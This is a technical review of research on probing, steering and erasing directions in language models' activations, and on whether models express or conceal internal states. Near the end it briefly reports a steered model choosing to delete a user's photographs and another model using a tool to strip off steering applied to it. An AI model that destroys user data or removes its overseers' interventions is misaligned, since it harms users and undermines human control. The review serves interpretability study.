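- Induce the state in several ways, with independently written prompts, and check the model's behaviour in each cell. An overall lying rate of 50% could come from a model that always gives the same answer.
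- Inspect rewritten examples for leaked answers, and keep all versions of a problem on the same side of the split between training and test data.
- Report the probe's scores separately for the cells in which the state and the confound disagree. A pooled AUROC can look good even if the probe gets these cells wrong.
- When comparing conditions, score them with one frozen probe as well as with refitted ones.

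## Steering and erasing directions

Interventions test whether a model uses the information that a probe detects. Interventions on difficulty directions have given conflicting results. In one study, moving activations along such a direction lengthened or shortened the models' reasoning, but in two others it had no detectable effect on length.

### Steering and its controls

Steering replaces an activation h with

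h′ = h + α s d̂

Here d̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, s is the standard deviation of the activations' projections onto it, and α is the strength. Some studies instead add a multiple λ of the raw difference in means, so λ = 1 shifts an activation by the full distance between the two class means. A strength of 0.2 in one paper can therefore change the activations more than a strength of 2 in another.

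Adding almost any vector to a model's activations changes its output if the vector is large enough, so researchers need to repeat the experiment with other vectors of the same length. The usual controls are a random direction and one orthogonal to the direction under study. Random directions are already nearly orthogonal to that direction, so the second control is mostly equivalent to the first. Both are fairly weak controls, because a random direction mostly misses the directions along which activations vary most. A direction fitted to shuffled labels, or to an unrelated property such as topic, is a stronger control.

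Outperforming the controls still doesn't establish what a direction represents. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) tested steering vectors built from one set of behavioural questions on other sets. For four of the five target sets, the vector that most often shifted answers the intended way came from a different set. One of these vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.42 with the target set's own vector.

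### Sufficient and necessary directions

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a change in behaviour, and removing it tests whether the original behaviour depends on it. A direction can pass either test and fail the other.

Suppose an activation has two components, a and c, and a model writes 1,000 + 500(a + c) tokens of reasoning. On ordinary text, a is 1 for hard problems and 0 for easy ones, while c is always 0. Adding 1 to c makes the model write 500 more tokens, so changing c is sufficient to lengthen the reasoning. But removing c has no effect on ordinary text, because c is already 0 for both hard and easy problems.

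The opposite failure occurs when information is duplicated. If a and c are both 1 on hard problems and the model responds to whichever is larger, removing either one leaves the length unchanged, even though the model uses both. A test of necessity therefore has to remove every copy that the model could use instead.

### Three ways to erase a label

The simplest erasure projects out one direction:

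h′ = h − (h · d̂) d̂

All activations then have the same score along d̂, but a probe may still be able to read the label from other directions. Take the earlier pair of numbers, which each have variance 1 and have a covariance of 0.8, and suppose the first is the problem's difficulty. The best linear probe for difficulty has weights (1, 0). Projecting out that direction removes the first number, but the second still has a correlation of 0.8 with difficulty.

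In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), researchers fit a probe, project out its weights, and repeat on what remains until a new probe can no longer predict the label. In the example, the second round removes the second number too, which leaves nothing, even though part of that number was unrelated to difficulty.

*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that erases the label in one step and changes the activations as little as possible. It first rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, then projects out the directions that correlate with the label, and finally reverses the rescaling. For a single label, this simplifies to

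h′ = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · c)] c

where μ is the mean activation, w holds the weights of an unpenalised least-squares probe, and c is the covariance of each activation dimension with the label. The vector c is also the probe's activation pattern. The formula thus uses the weights to measure how much of the label is present and the pattern to subtract it. In the example, w is (1, 0) and c is (1, 0.8), so the second number becomes itself minus 0.8 times the first. It no longer correlates with difficulty, and its unrelated part survives.

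*LEACE* also proves that a linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the mean activation differs between classes. Because the classifier is linear, its average score for a class is its score at the class mean. For the usual convex loss functions, the average loss is never lower than the loss at the average score. So if all the classes have the same mean, always guessing the score at that mean does at least as well as using the activations.

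Projecting out the difference in means erases a two-class label completely, while projecting out a probe's weights usually doesn't. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that projecting out the difference in means is identical to LEACE when activations have a mean of zero and vary equally and independently in all dimensions. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so LEACE preserves more of them.

The guarantee holds only for linear classifiers on the data used to fit the eraser, so researchers have to check new data and nonlinear probes separately. Erasing a numerical difficulty score removes only a straight-line trend. Dividing the problems into several difficulty levels and equalising the mean activations of those levels would also remove a U-shaped pattern.

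### Erasing difficulty before refitting a state probe

Erasure can also test whether a state probe depends on difficulty, without running the model again. A researcher fits an eraser for difficulty on the training problems, applies it to all the activations, trains a new state probe on the result, and tests it on held-out problems. The probe has to be new because the old one was trained on activations that still encoded difficulty.

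*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) identifies a serious problem with this test when the state and difficulty labels are correlated. It proves that an eraser can't equalise the means of easy and hard examples both overall and within each state without removing all linear signal for the state.

The earlier four-cell example shows why. Confidence adds 1 to the first number, and an easy problem adds 3 to the second. Suppose half the problems are easy, and the model is confident on 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The easy and hard means then differ by (0.8, 3), and the 0.8 comes from confidence. The table shows the scores that remain after two kinds of erasure.

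| Cell | Share of data | Overall difference erased | Difference within each state erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, easy | 45% | 0.2 | 1 |
| Confident, hard | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Doubtful, easy | 5% | −0.8 | 0 |
| Doubtful, hard | 45% | 0 | 0 |

After the overall erasure, the average gap between confident and doubtful examples falls from 1 to 0.36. With noisy activations, a refitted probe would make the confidence signal look much weaker than it is. Difficulty is still readable within each state, where hard problems score 0.8 higher than easy ones.

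The second method removes only the difference between easy and hard examples that share a state. Task-conditional LEACE, a version by He and colleagues, needs both labels to fit the eraser but then applies the same transformation to every example. They tested it on image models, not language models. In chest X-rays, where a chest tube is strongly associated with the diagnosis, ordinary LEACE left the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The conditional version recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that LEACE had lost and kept leakage within a margin set in advance.

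A drop in a confidence probe's performance after overall erasure is therefore ambiguous. The study should compare it with the drop from erasing the same number of random directions. A signal that remains after conditional erasure is better evidence of something besides the difficulty label, but it could still reflect forms of difficulty that the label misses. Subtracting each problem's mean activation, as Bulut did, removes those too, but it requires several attempts per problem.

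### Difficulty and the path of the activations

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, ran the most varied tests of a difficulty direction. They recorded activations every ten tokens while models solved 500 problems each in competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold). They compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. They estimated difficulty with a Rasch model fitted to the answers of 32 language models.

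One analysis treats the recorded activations as a path and measures its directness, the straight-line distance from start to end divided by the total distance travelled. Longer paths tend to be less direct simply because they have more steps. A random walk of N steps ends about √N steps from its start, so its directness is around 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.03 after 1,000. Harder problems lead to longer solutions, so their paths would look less direct even if difficulty had no other effect.

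To correct for length, Gjølbye and colleagues fit a regression for each model and layer:

directness = β₀ + β₁ log N + ε

N is the number of tokens in the solution. They then correlate the leftover part, ε, with difficulty. On programming problems, the median correlation for the reasoning models changed from −0.73 before the correction to +0.41 after it, compared with −0.04 for the ordinary models. In mathematics, the corrected values were +0.05 for the reasoning models and −0.11 for the ordinary ones. On satisfiability they were +0.26 and +0.24, so reasoning training made little difference there.

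Length is clearly a confound, but the size of the corrected effect is uncertain. Replacing log N with 1/√N ranked the models almost identically (correlation 0.96), but comparing solutions within bins of similar length gave a correlation of −0.62 with the original ranking. This disagreement is a reason for caution because the binned comparison makes the fewest assumptions about how length affects directness.

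The researchers next asked whether the linear difficulty direction produces the link between difficulty and directness. They ran four tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

- They projected the probe's direction out of the recorded paths. The correlation changed by no more than 0.02% at any of five layers, no more than with 100 random directions.
- They used INLP until difficulty was almost unreadable. Three rounds lowered the variance that a probe could explain from 21.5% to 1.2% in programming, and six rounds lowered it from 29.5% to 1.7% in mathematics. The correlations with directness stayed at 0.483 and 0.173.
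- They estimated how much of the link the probe's predicted difficulty could account for. The ratio was 0.17 in programming, with an interval from 0.001 to 3.16, and 5.05 in mathematics, with an interval from 0.75 to 371. Intervals this wide say almost nothing.
- They steered the model during its reasoning, at strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations, along the difficulty direction, a random one and an orthogonal one.

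The table gives part of the steering results for programming.

| Strength | Correlation: difficulty direction | Correlation: random | Correlation: orthogonal | Length: difficulty direction | Length: random | Length: orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.420 | 0.351 | 0.441 | 39,490 | 40,248 | 38,197 |
| 0 | 0.526 | 0.372 | 0.324 | 39,279 | 40,531 | 38,894 |
| +3 | 0.355 | 0.318 | 0.451 | 39,942 | 40,188 | 39,632 |

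Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that difficulty is readable but plays no part in the dynamics that shape the path, which is a broader claim than their evidence supports. The first two tests altered recordings after the model had finished, so they can't show what the model would have done without the direction. They were also unlikely to detect an effect, because directness depends on movement in all 3,584 dimensions, and removing one to six of them rarely changes it much.

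Steering was the only real intervention. At strength 0, nothing is added to the activations, so the three correlations in that row should differ only by noise. They range from 0.324 to 0.526, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect. The lengths vary much less and seem to rule out changes of more than about 5%. However, the reported average lengths exceed the paper's general limit of 32,768 tokens per solution, so this experiment must have used a different unit or limit.

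The lack of an effect on length may also come from how the researchers fitted the direction. Before training the probe, they removed the parts of the activations and difficulty scores that length could predict. This makes sense for studying directness, but it removes the part of difficulty most likely to control how long the model reasons.

### A pre-registered push

Ishraq and colleagues trained their direction to predict the logarithm of reasoning length, so it should be better suited to changing length. Their probes use the average activation over the prompt. Across four models, the predictions correlated with actual length at 0.77 to 0.79 on held-out problems.

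Single-layer probes predicted difficulty throughout the network, with a correlation of 0.69 in the first tenth of the layers and 0.78 between half and three quarters of the way through. Restricting the probes to the main principal components at each layer gave correlations of 0.45 with one component, 0.63 with five and 0.75 with 20. A linear probe always uses a single direction, so these results mean that the best direction combines many components.

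The twelve surface features explain about half the variance in the probe's score, but on their own they predicted length with a correlation of only 0.52. Word frequencies reached 0.60. The activations therefore contain information beyond surface form, though phrases such as "irreducible fraction" were associated with long predictions and "compute" with short ones.

The researchers preregistered the steering test. They shifted Qwen3.5-4B's layer 15 activations by two standard deviations at every prompt token, then had the model solve 60 problems twice in each condition. Changes in length are in log-tokens, where 0.1 is about 10%.

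| Push | Change in reasoning length (95% interval) | Change in the probe's prediction at later layers |
|---|---|---|
| +2, difficulty direction | −0.003 (−0.114 to +0.111) | +0.187 |
| −2, difficulty direction | −0.004 (−0.122 to +0.113) | −0.186 |
| +2, random direction | +0.062 (−0.047 to +0.167) | +0.012 |

This null result is more informative than most. The last column shows that the push reached later layers, and accuracy stayed between 93% and 96%, so the push didn't damage the model. The researchers calculated that if length followed the probe's prediction exactly, it would differ by 0.26 to 0.37 between the positive and negative pushes. They observed a difference of 0.001, with an interval from −0.099 to +0.111.

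The experiment rules out the expected effect for one direction at one layer and strength in one model. Ishraq and colleagues acknowledge that steering more strongly, or along many directions at once, could still produce the effect.

### A direction that changes reasoning length

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found a large effect with a different kind of vector. They computed the mean activation at the start of reasoning for each difficulty level of the MATH benchmark, then subtracted the level-1 mean from the means for levels 2 to 5. The four resulting vectors had pairwise cosines of about 0.99 and were longer for harder levels. Subtracting the same mean makes the vectors somewhat similar, but unrelated means would give cosines of only about 0.5.

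At each layer, they averaged the four vectors and added λ times the average at every token position. The table shows the number of reasoning tokens, with accuracy in brackets, on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options.

| Model | λ = −0.2 | λ = −0.05 | λ = 0 | λ = +0.05 | λ = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 (6%) | 6,244 (28%) | 6,998 (34%) | 7,326 (36%) | 8,380 (40%) |
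| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 (15%) | 6,035 (44%) | 6,366 (51%) | 6,168 (52%) | 5,137 (50%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 (17%) | 4,696 (45%) | 5,882 (56%) | 6,392 (57%) | 7,275 (54%) |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 (48%) | 7,473 (60%) | 8,088 (61%) | 8,811 (61%) | 9,863 (56%) |

Three of these models wrote more as λ increased across the values shown. The 14-billion-parameter model instead wrote less when steered strongly in either direction. It did the same when generating code, but when predicting the output of programs, it wrote more as λ increased.

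Negative steering raised the output score of the marker that ends the reasoning, and positive steering lowered it. Multiplying that score by a constant did not reproduce the effect of steering. In the 7-billion-parameter model, doubling the score shortened the reasoning on MATH problems to 1,013 tokens but lengthened the final answer to 5,795. The vector therefore seems to do more than uniformly change the likelihood of stopping.

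The strongest negative pushes are poor evidence of control, because they lowered three of the models' accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. The short outputs from these models probably reflect a breakdown, not just less effort. The milder pushes are more convincing because output length and accuracy changed gradually. Sheng and colleagues compare different strengths of one vector but report no results for a random vector of equal magnitude, so even these effects could partly be a general response to disturbance. However, a general response would not easily explain why opposite pushes have opposite effects on output length.

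Sheng and colleagues call the vector a plan for reasoning strength, but that name is also open to question because they built the vector from difficulty levels. The vector might make the model represent the problem as harder and therefore write more, or it might set the length directly. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, but a vector built from long and short attempts at the same problem would help.

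### Why the results differ

| | Sheng and colleagues | Ishraq and colleagues | Gjølbye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | MATH level | Reasoning length | Difficulty for 32 models, with length removed |
| Vector | Difference in means | Probe weights | Probe weights |
| Where added | Every layer and token | One layer, prompt tokens | One layer, reasoning tokens |
| Largest push | 0.2 of the average mean difference, at each layer | 2 standard deviations | 3 standard deviations |
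| Effect on length | Usually follows the push | None detected | None detected |

The choice of model can't explain the whole conflict, because the first and last studies both used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In the first, the model's reasoning on code generation varied from 1,906 to 10,233 tokens. The choice of label can't explain it either, since Ishraq and colleagues used length itself as the label and still found no effect.

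The amount of steering is a more likely reason. Each layer passes its activations on to the next, so additions at every layer accumulate. If the mean differences had the same length at each of the 7-billion-parameter model's 28 layers and passed through unchanged, a λ of 0.2 would add up to 5.6 times the mean difference. The real total will differ, but it could be well beyond the natural gap between easy and hard problems. The other two studies steered at one layer and measured their standard deviations on averaged activations, which vary less than those of individual tokens.

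The choice of steering vector probably matters too. A probe's weights can point in a very different direction from its activation pattern, partly because they include dimensions that only cancel noise. Steering along the weights also changes those dimensions, which doesn't happen when the state changes naturally, so it can raise the probe's score without reproducing what the model computes on harder problems.

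To test these explanations, a study would need to add both kinds of vector to the same model on the same problems, at one layer and at all layers. It should use random controls of the same length as each vector and report all strengths in the same units.

### Steering towards "easy"

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* reported that steering a 1.5-billion-parameter model towards "easy" made it more accurate, possibly by breaking repetitive loops. One of Sheng and colleagues' results fits that explanation. When their 1.5-billion-parameter model predicted the output of programs, steering with a λ of −0.2 shortened its reasoning from 4,683 to 1,972 tokens and raised accuracy from 9% to 26%. They found that its long outputs tended to stop following the instructions or get cut off.

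Shorter reasoning is less helpful to models without this problem. *VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models to make fewer checks. On 500 MATH problems, accuracy didn't change at difficulty level 1, but it fell by 2.0 percentage points at level 4 and 8.2 at level 5. On 128 harder competition problems, every steering method tested lowered the accuracy estimate at every model size. The lost checks may have been useful, or steering at every paragraph break may have disrupted longer arguments. Neither study shows that a model does better because it represents a problem as easier.

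### Strong pushes and weak directions

Strong steering can move activations outside the range that the model normally produces. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), a small Llama model's accuracy rose with steering strength and then began to decline, probably because stronger steering distorted its representations. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* found that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. Extreme strengths almost always shifted the answer scores, but often made the text incoherent or off topic. A study should therefore report accuracy and text quality at each strength, and base its conclusions on the range where both remain normal.

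A null result may instead mean that the researchers estimated the direction badly. Gjølbye and colleagues' programming probe explained only about a fifth of the variance in difficulty, so much of its direction could be noise. Before interpreting a null result, researchers should check that the direction is stable across halves of the data, that steering along it changes the score of a separately trained probe at later layers, and that the experiment is large enough to detect the expected effect. It would also help to test a vector already known to change reasoning length, as a positive control. If that vector has no effect in the same set-up, the set-up is at fault and the null result is not evidence about difficulty.

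## Comparing the probe with what the model says

Even when a probe detects something other than difficulty, the same information may appear somewhere in the model's output. Papers that claim to have found a hidden state often compare the probe only with the final answer, which leaves out most of that output.

### Levels of expression

A state can show at five levels.

| Level | What the researcher examines | Access needed |
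|---|---|---|
| Hidden activation | A probe's score | The model's internals |
| Logit margin | The output score for one answer minus the score for the other | Output scores |
| Chosen answer | The word or option the model picks | Text |
| Free text | The whole reply, including any written reasoning | Text |
| Self-report | The reply to a direct question about the state | Text |

For a yes-or-no question, the first three levels form a chain. Let h be the final-layer activation and u the model's output weights for YES minus those for NO. The margin is

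m = u · h

and a model that can only choose between the two words answers YES when m is positive. The margin keeps one number out of thousands, and the answer keeps only the sign of that number. Each step can lose information about the state but can't add any.

Free text and self-reports are outside this chain because the model does more computation with every token it writes, so reasoning can produce a correct answer that wasn't reflected in the first margin. The state counts as unexpressed only if a probe beats the best predictor at each of the other levels on the same held-out examples.

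A final-layer probe that beats the margin has found information missing from the margin's two scores, but the full set of scores normally contains it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* notes that a single linear step turns the final activation into scores for every word in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the activation, so someone with all the scores could normally reconstruct the activation.

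### A verdict behind a misplaced threshold

Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions. Villuri and colleagues built the questions from 30 proof structures, each in 20 topics, and used every problem once with its true conclusion and once with an altered one. The model's accuracy was therefore at chance. The margin still ranked the conclusions well, but not as well as the probe did.

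The mean margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so even the lowest margins produced a YES. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 structures, at a margin of about 2.93, and applied it to the thirtieth. Repeating this for every structure raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. A threshold at the median margin did equally well, and setting it requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

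Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin moved to 0.01 standard deviations from zero, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUROC of the margin changed little, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mainly moved the threshold. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the model reached 90.2% accuracy, about the same as the probe's 89.8%.

The researchers also varied the wording, answer labels and option order for five models. Across 90 combinations, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Some of this correlation is inevitable, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on balanced data. Each model's margin AUROC varied two to eight times less than its accuracy, which is a more informative result.

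| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, YES or NO only | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC, margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage (95% interval) | 0.076 (0.057 to 0.096) | 0.010 (0.001 to 0.019) | 0.008 (0.000 to 0.019) |

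The largest model's free replies were less accurate because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Someone who looked only at the free replies would have found another large gap between the probe and the model's behaviour, but for this trivial reason.

The probe's remaining advantage in the two larger models is very small. Of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong, the probe got 52 right (63.4%). But its accuracy on all questions was 95.0%, compared with 93.2% for the model, so it also missed about 30 that the model got right.

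The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe had labelled training examples and the margin had none. A probe given the conclusion without its premises still reached 0.817, so part of the signal is how plausible a conclusion sounds by itself. The best evidence of a real verdict comes from conclusions that kept the same words but swapped the roles of two participants. For these, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

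### Three reasons for an uninformative answer

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases in which the answers contain no information about the label.

| Case | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | Shift the threshold |
| Misaligned output direction | Near 0.5 | High | Use the activations |
| Absent information | Low | Equally low | None from a new threshold or a linear probe |

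Real results can mix these cases. On the logic task, the small model had mostly a threshold problem, with some misalignment. The researchers also gave it a maze task, in which it checked whether a series of moves led to a stated end point. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was little information to find. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704. That gap of 0.118 is larger than the 0.008 to 0.076 that the paper's conclusions give for concealed information.

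One of their results fits none of the three cases. When the letters A and B stood for the two verdicts, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one option order, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but in reverse. Reversing the margin's sign would fix this, but shifting the threshold can't.

Whether information seems absent from the activations also depends on the type of probe. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions from its activations during reasoning. A linear probe was 31.85% accurate, only slightly better than chance, but a probe that learned which tokens to attend to was 87.98% accurate. The same kind of probe trained on random labels performed at chance, so the more accurate probe wasn't solving the questions itself.

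### When the model writes its own answer

Most claims about hidden knowledge come from studies of models that write answers freely. Villuri and colleagues tested this setting by asking models to write the conclusion. They then used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness, to predict whether the conclusion was correct.

With correctness labels based on keywords, these features had an AUROC of 0.870 on new data and the hidden-state probe had 0.856. With more careful labels from two language-model judges, the features beat the probe on the 4B model by 0.947 to 0.818 under a strict standard and 0.970 to 0.837 under a lenient one. Combining the two sets of predictors gave no improvement.

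The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which made their errors unusually easy to spot. Ten such text features would probably do worse on fluent, complete answers from a stronger model. Still, the result shows that a probe's success can't establish hidden knowledge unless the probe is compared with a baseline that uses the text.

The labels also caused problems. Keyword matching counted 15.7% of conclusions as correct, while the strict judges accepted 5.5%. Since keyword labels partly depend on surface features of the answer, any probe that detects those features will seem to detect correctness, even on new data.

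### Evidence for a remaining gap

Some output baselines are much stronger than others. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared a probe with three output baselines on medical questions. The probe beat the entropy of the output tokens by 0.13 to 0.31 AUROC, and agreement between repeated answers by 0.06 to 0.11. The best baseline was P(True), the probability that a model assigns to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. The probe beat P(True) by 0.05 and 0.04 on two small models, but the probe and P(True) were nearly equal on two larger models.

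Recalibration can also change the result. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the probes matched or beat the output-based confidence scores before recalibration. Afterwards, most output-based scores had a lower calibration error, although the linear probe still had the lowest squared error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) restricts the comparison to the half of the items where a model is most confident. On datasets where 74% to 83% of those confident answers were right, a probe could add little.

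*Inside-Out* (2025) provides better evidence for a gap. It measures how often a score ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one to the same factual question. A score from the hidden states beat every output-based score, including P(True), in all 12 combinations of three models and four kinds of fact. The average advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Question difficulty can't explain this, because each comparison is between answers to the same question.

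In *Say What You Know*, Wei, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared a final-layer probe with the output score of a model that processes images and video as well as text. On eight tasks, including detecting hateful memes and answering questions about pathology images, the probe's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the output score's. On posts about disasters, the probe had an AUROC of 0.982 and the output score 0.891. Wei and colleagues attribute the errors on that task mainly to the threshold, but changing a threshold doesn't affect the AUROC, so it can't explain the difference of 0.09.

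They explain the gaps geometrically. The probe direction and the output direction were between 86.2 and 88.7 degrees apart, which they take to mean that the output depends very little on what the probe reads. Random directions would be 90 degrees apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9. All eight angles are below 90 degrees, six of them by more than two standard deviations and the smallest by more than four, so the directions are slightly but reliably aligned.

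The two scores were also related, even though their directions were nearly at right angles. On hateful memes, the output was right 65.8% of the time and the probe 74.3%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 58% of the memes, but they agreed on 76%. In Villuri and colleagues' logic experiment, the cosine between the output direction and the difference between the class means was only 0.19 to 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of 75 to 79 degrees. Even so, the output direction in the 4B model separated valid from invalid conclusions as well as the probe did.

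The probe may also have learned the task itself rather than extracting information the model already represented. It was trained on labels that reflect how annotators defined "hateful" or "informative", while the model was given only a prompt. Training a classifier on the same labels with features from a separate model would show how much of the gap between the probe and the model's answers comes from learning the annotators' standards.

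Wei and colleagues then trained a small network to steer the model when the probe and the output disagreed. This brought the answers close to the probe's accuracy, but that doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge. For a yes-or-no question, reversing the output whenever it disagrees with the probe gives exactly the probe's answers. They recognised this shortcut, so they also applied the steering where the probe and output agreed. It preserved 91.5% of those answers, whereas reversal would preserve none.

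### Grounds for abstaining

A model may also detect that a question has no answer and reply anyway. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, tested this with 1,404 matched pairs of simulated physics videos and questions. In one version the outcome can be determined. In the other, a change such as a wall in front of a collision makes it impossible to know. Models should answer the first and abstain on the second, and their score is

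accuracy × max(0, correct abstention rate − false abstention rate)

The best of 16 models scored only 0.292 when the prompt didn't mention abstaining. It was right on 63% of the answerable questions and abstained on 49% of the unanswerable ones. Linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B separated answerable from unanswerable cases in new kinds of data with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.91. The highest figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test results to choose the best layer. On cases where the model had wrongly given an answer, the AUROCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.88.

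The signal transferred between some quite different cases, such as hidden collisions and questions with a false premise, so it detects more than walls. But telling models in the prompt to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient corrected much of their failure to abstain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 30% to 83%, while its false abstentions rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. Its original answers may reflect an assumption that users want a best guess.

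Some of the doubt also appeared in the model's written reasoning, which expressed doubt in 17% to 24% of wrongly answered cases even though the final answer didn't.

The effect of steering also seemed to depend on the prompt. Adding the probe-like direction to Qwen3-VL-8B raised abstention on answerable videos from 11% to 54% when the prompt allowed abstaining, but only from 0% to 1% with the standard prompt, which didn't mention abstaining. A comparison with the model's output score for "I don't know" would show whether the standard prompt removes the signal from the output or only keeps it below the threshold for abstaining.

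### Planted states and self-report

Self-report studies need a way to know what state the model is in, and one option is to induce a state by steering and then ask about it. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, used a published "pain" direction, fitted to descriptions of pain and matched descriptions of other feelings. Ferrara added it to the activations of Llama and Qwen models while they read and answered neutral tasks, then asked in a new turn whether anything had changed. At the usual steering strength, the added vector was about 60% as long as a typical activation.

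The models had to choose among pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and dose, the 7B and 8B models never named pain. In the remaining combination, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, but it also did so in 3 of 120 when it was given only the altered text with the steering removed. Qwen2.5-32B never named it in 2,880 steered trials.

A linear probe at the start of the report separated pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% from the altered text alone. In Llama, a probe at the last layer still identified the condition with 99.5% accuracy. However, the planted pain did not appear in the model's chosen answer, and the log-probability of the pain option changed by only −0.01. Injected joy and ocean directions raised the log-probabilities of their own options by 1.06 and 2.22.

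The models did not report pain when steered along the pain direction, but the steering affected their choices and their writing. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% of trials under the pain direction, 29% under the sadness direction, 23% under a random direction and none without steering. When unsteered models read answers produced at the highest steering strength, presented as someone else's writing, they named pain in 15% to 79% of cases, depending on the model.

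When Ferrara kept the steering on throughout, the models still named pain in at most 1.9% of trials at the usual dose, so switching it off before asking doesn't explain the missing reports. At a higher dose, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage, because the steering affected whatever it described.

Ferrara added a large, known vector, which helps explain the probe's high accuracy. That accuracy shows that traces of the vector reached the report, but not that the model represented itself as being in pain. It is also unclear whether "pain" is the right name for the state. At the usual dose, nine of Llama's ten completions of "I feel" contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless", but none of its 160 completions across all conditions contained a word for physical pain. Not choosing "pain" might therefore be a reasonable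 answer for a model in that state.

After Ferrara trained a small set of extra weights on examples with identical text, the models named the planted state correctly on every held-out task. But when the training covered six directions, Llama named none of five new ones correctly, and Qwen was correct at most 6% of the time with the wording used in training. The training may have taught the models to recognise particular vectors rather than to report their internal states in general.

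Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, steered models toward a positive or negative state while they processed the description of one of two imaginary zones. They kept the text identical and turned off the steering before asking the model to choose a zone, so the runs differed only in the stored results of earlier computation. Positive steering made five of seven models favour the zone described during steering, and stronger steering produced larger shifts.

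In a separate experiment, OLMo-2-32B could use a tool to remove steering. It did so on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, 7% under random directions and 4% to 5% under positive steering. In one case, it removed the steering while writing that it had no personal experiences. This experiment didn't hold the text fixed, so the model may have been reacting to its own gloomy writing.

These results support both sides of the argument about hidden states. The planted state influenced the model's choices without leaving a trace in the text, as a functional feeling might. But the effect was about as large when the steered descriptions were of someone else's visit, and the planted state also changed the model's predictions about a person who had never been to either zone. The model seems to have treated the state as a property of the place rather than as a record of how it felt.

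When researchers plant a state, they control its cause and can keep the task fixed, which rules out task difficulty as an explanation. They can then test whether information from one part of the computation reaches a choice or a report, but not how often similar states arise naturally. A natural state builds up through many layers and comes with the context that caused it, while a planted one may be unusually strong and conflict with the rest of the activations. Whether a model reports a planted state therefore doesn't establish whether it would report a natural one.

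### When asking changes the measurement

Measuring natural states avoids these problems but adds another. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tracked wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models across 100 ten-turn conversations. After every turn, they asked for a rating from 0 to 9, without leaving the question in the conversation.

The ratings were more closely related to the probe score at the start of the answer than to the score before the question. Among combinations of model and state with a significant positive association, the score at the start of the answer explained 13.6% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 2.0% for the score before the question.

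The question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of an ordinary reply. A question about the length of the last response moved it by the same amount. The model's state may have changed, but a simpler explanation is that a request for a number shifts the score by itself. In either case, a score taken after the question doesn't measure the same thing as one taken at the start of an ordinary reply.

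Steering along a probe's direction changed the corresponding rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations, so the ratings were not simply random. But a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of the 32. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probe's score after the question may also partly reflect the number the model was about to produce.

A mismatch between a model's confidence rating and a probe reading is weak evidence of a concealed state. A study of confidence should read the probe before and after asking "How sure are you?" and include an unrelated question in the same format. Otherwise the researcher can't tell whether the model misreported its confidence or the question changed the probe reading.

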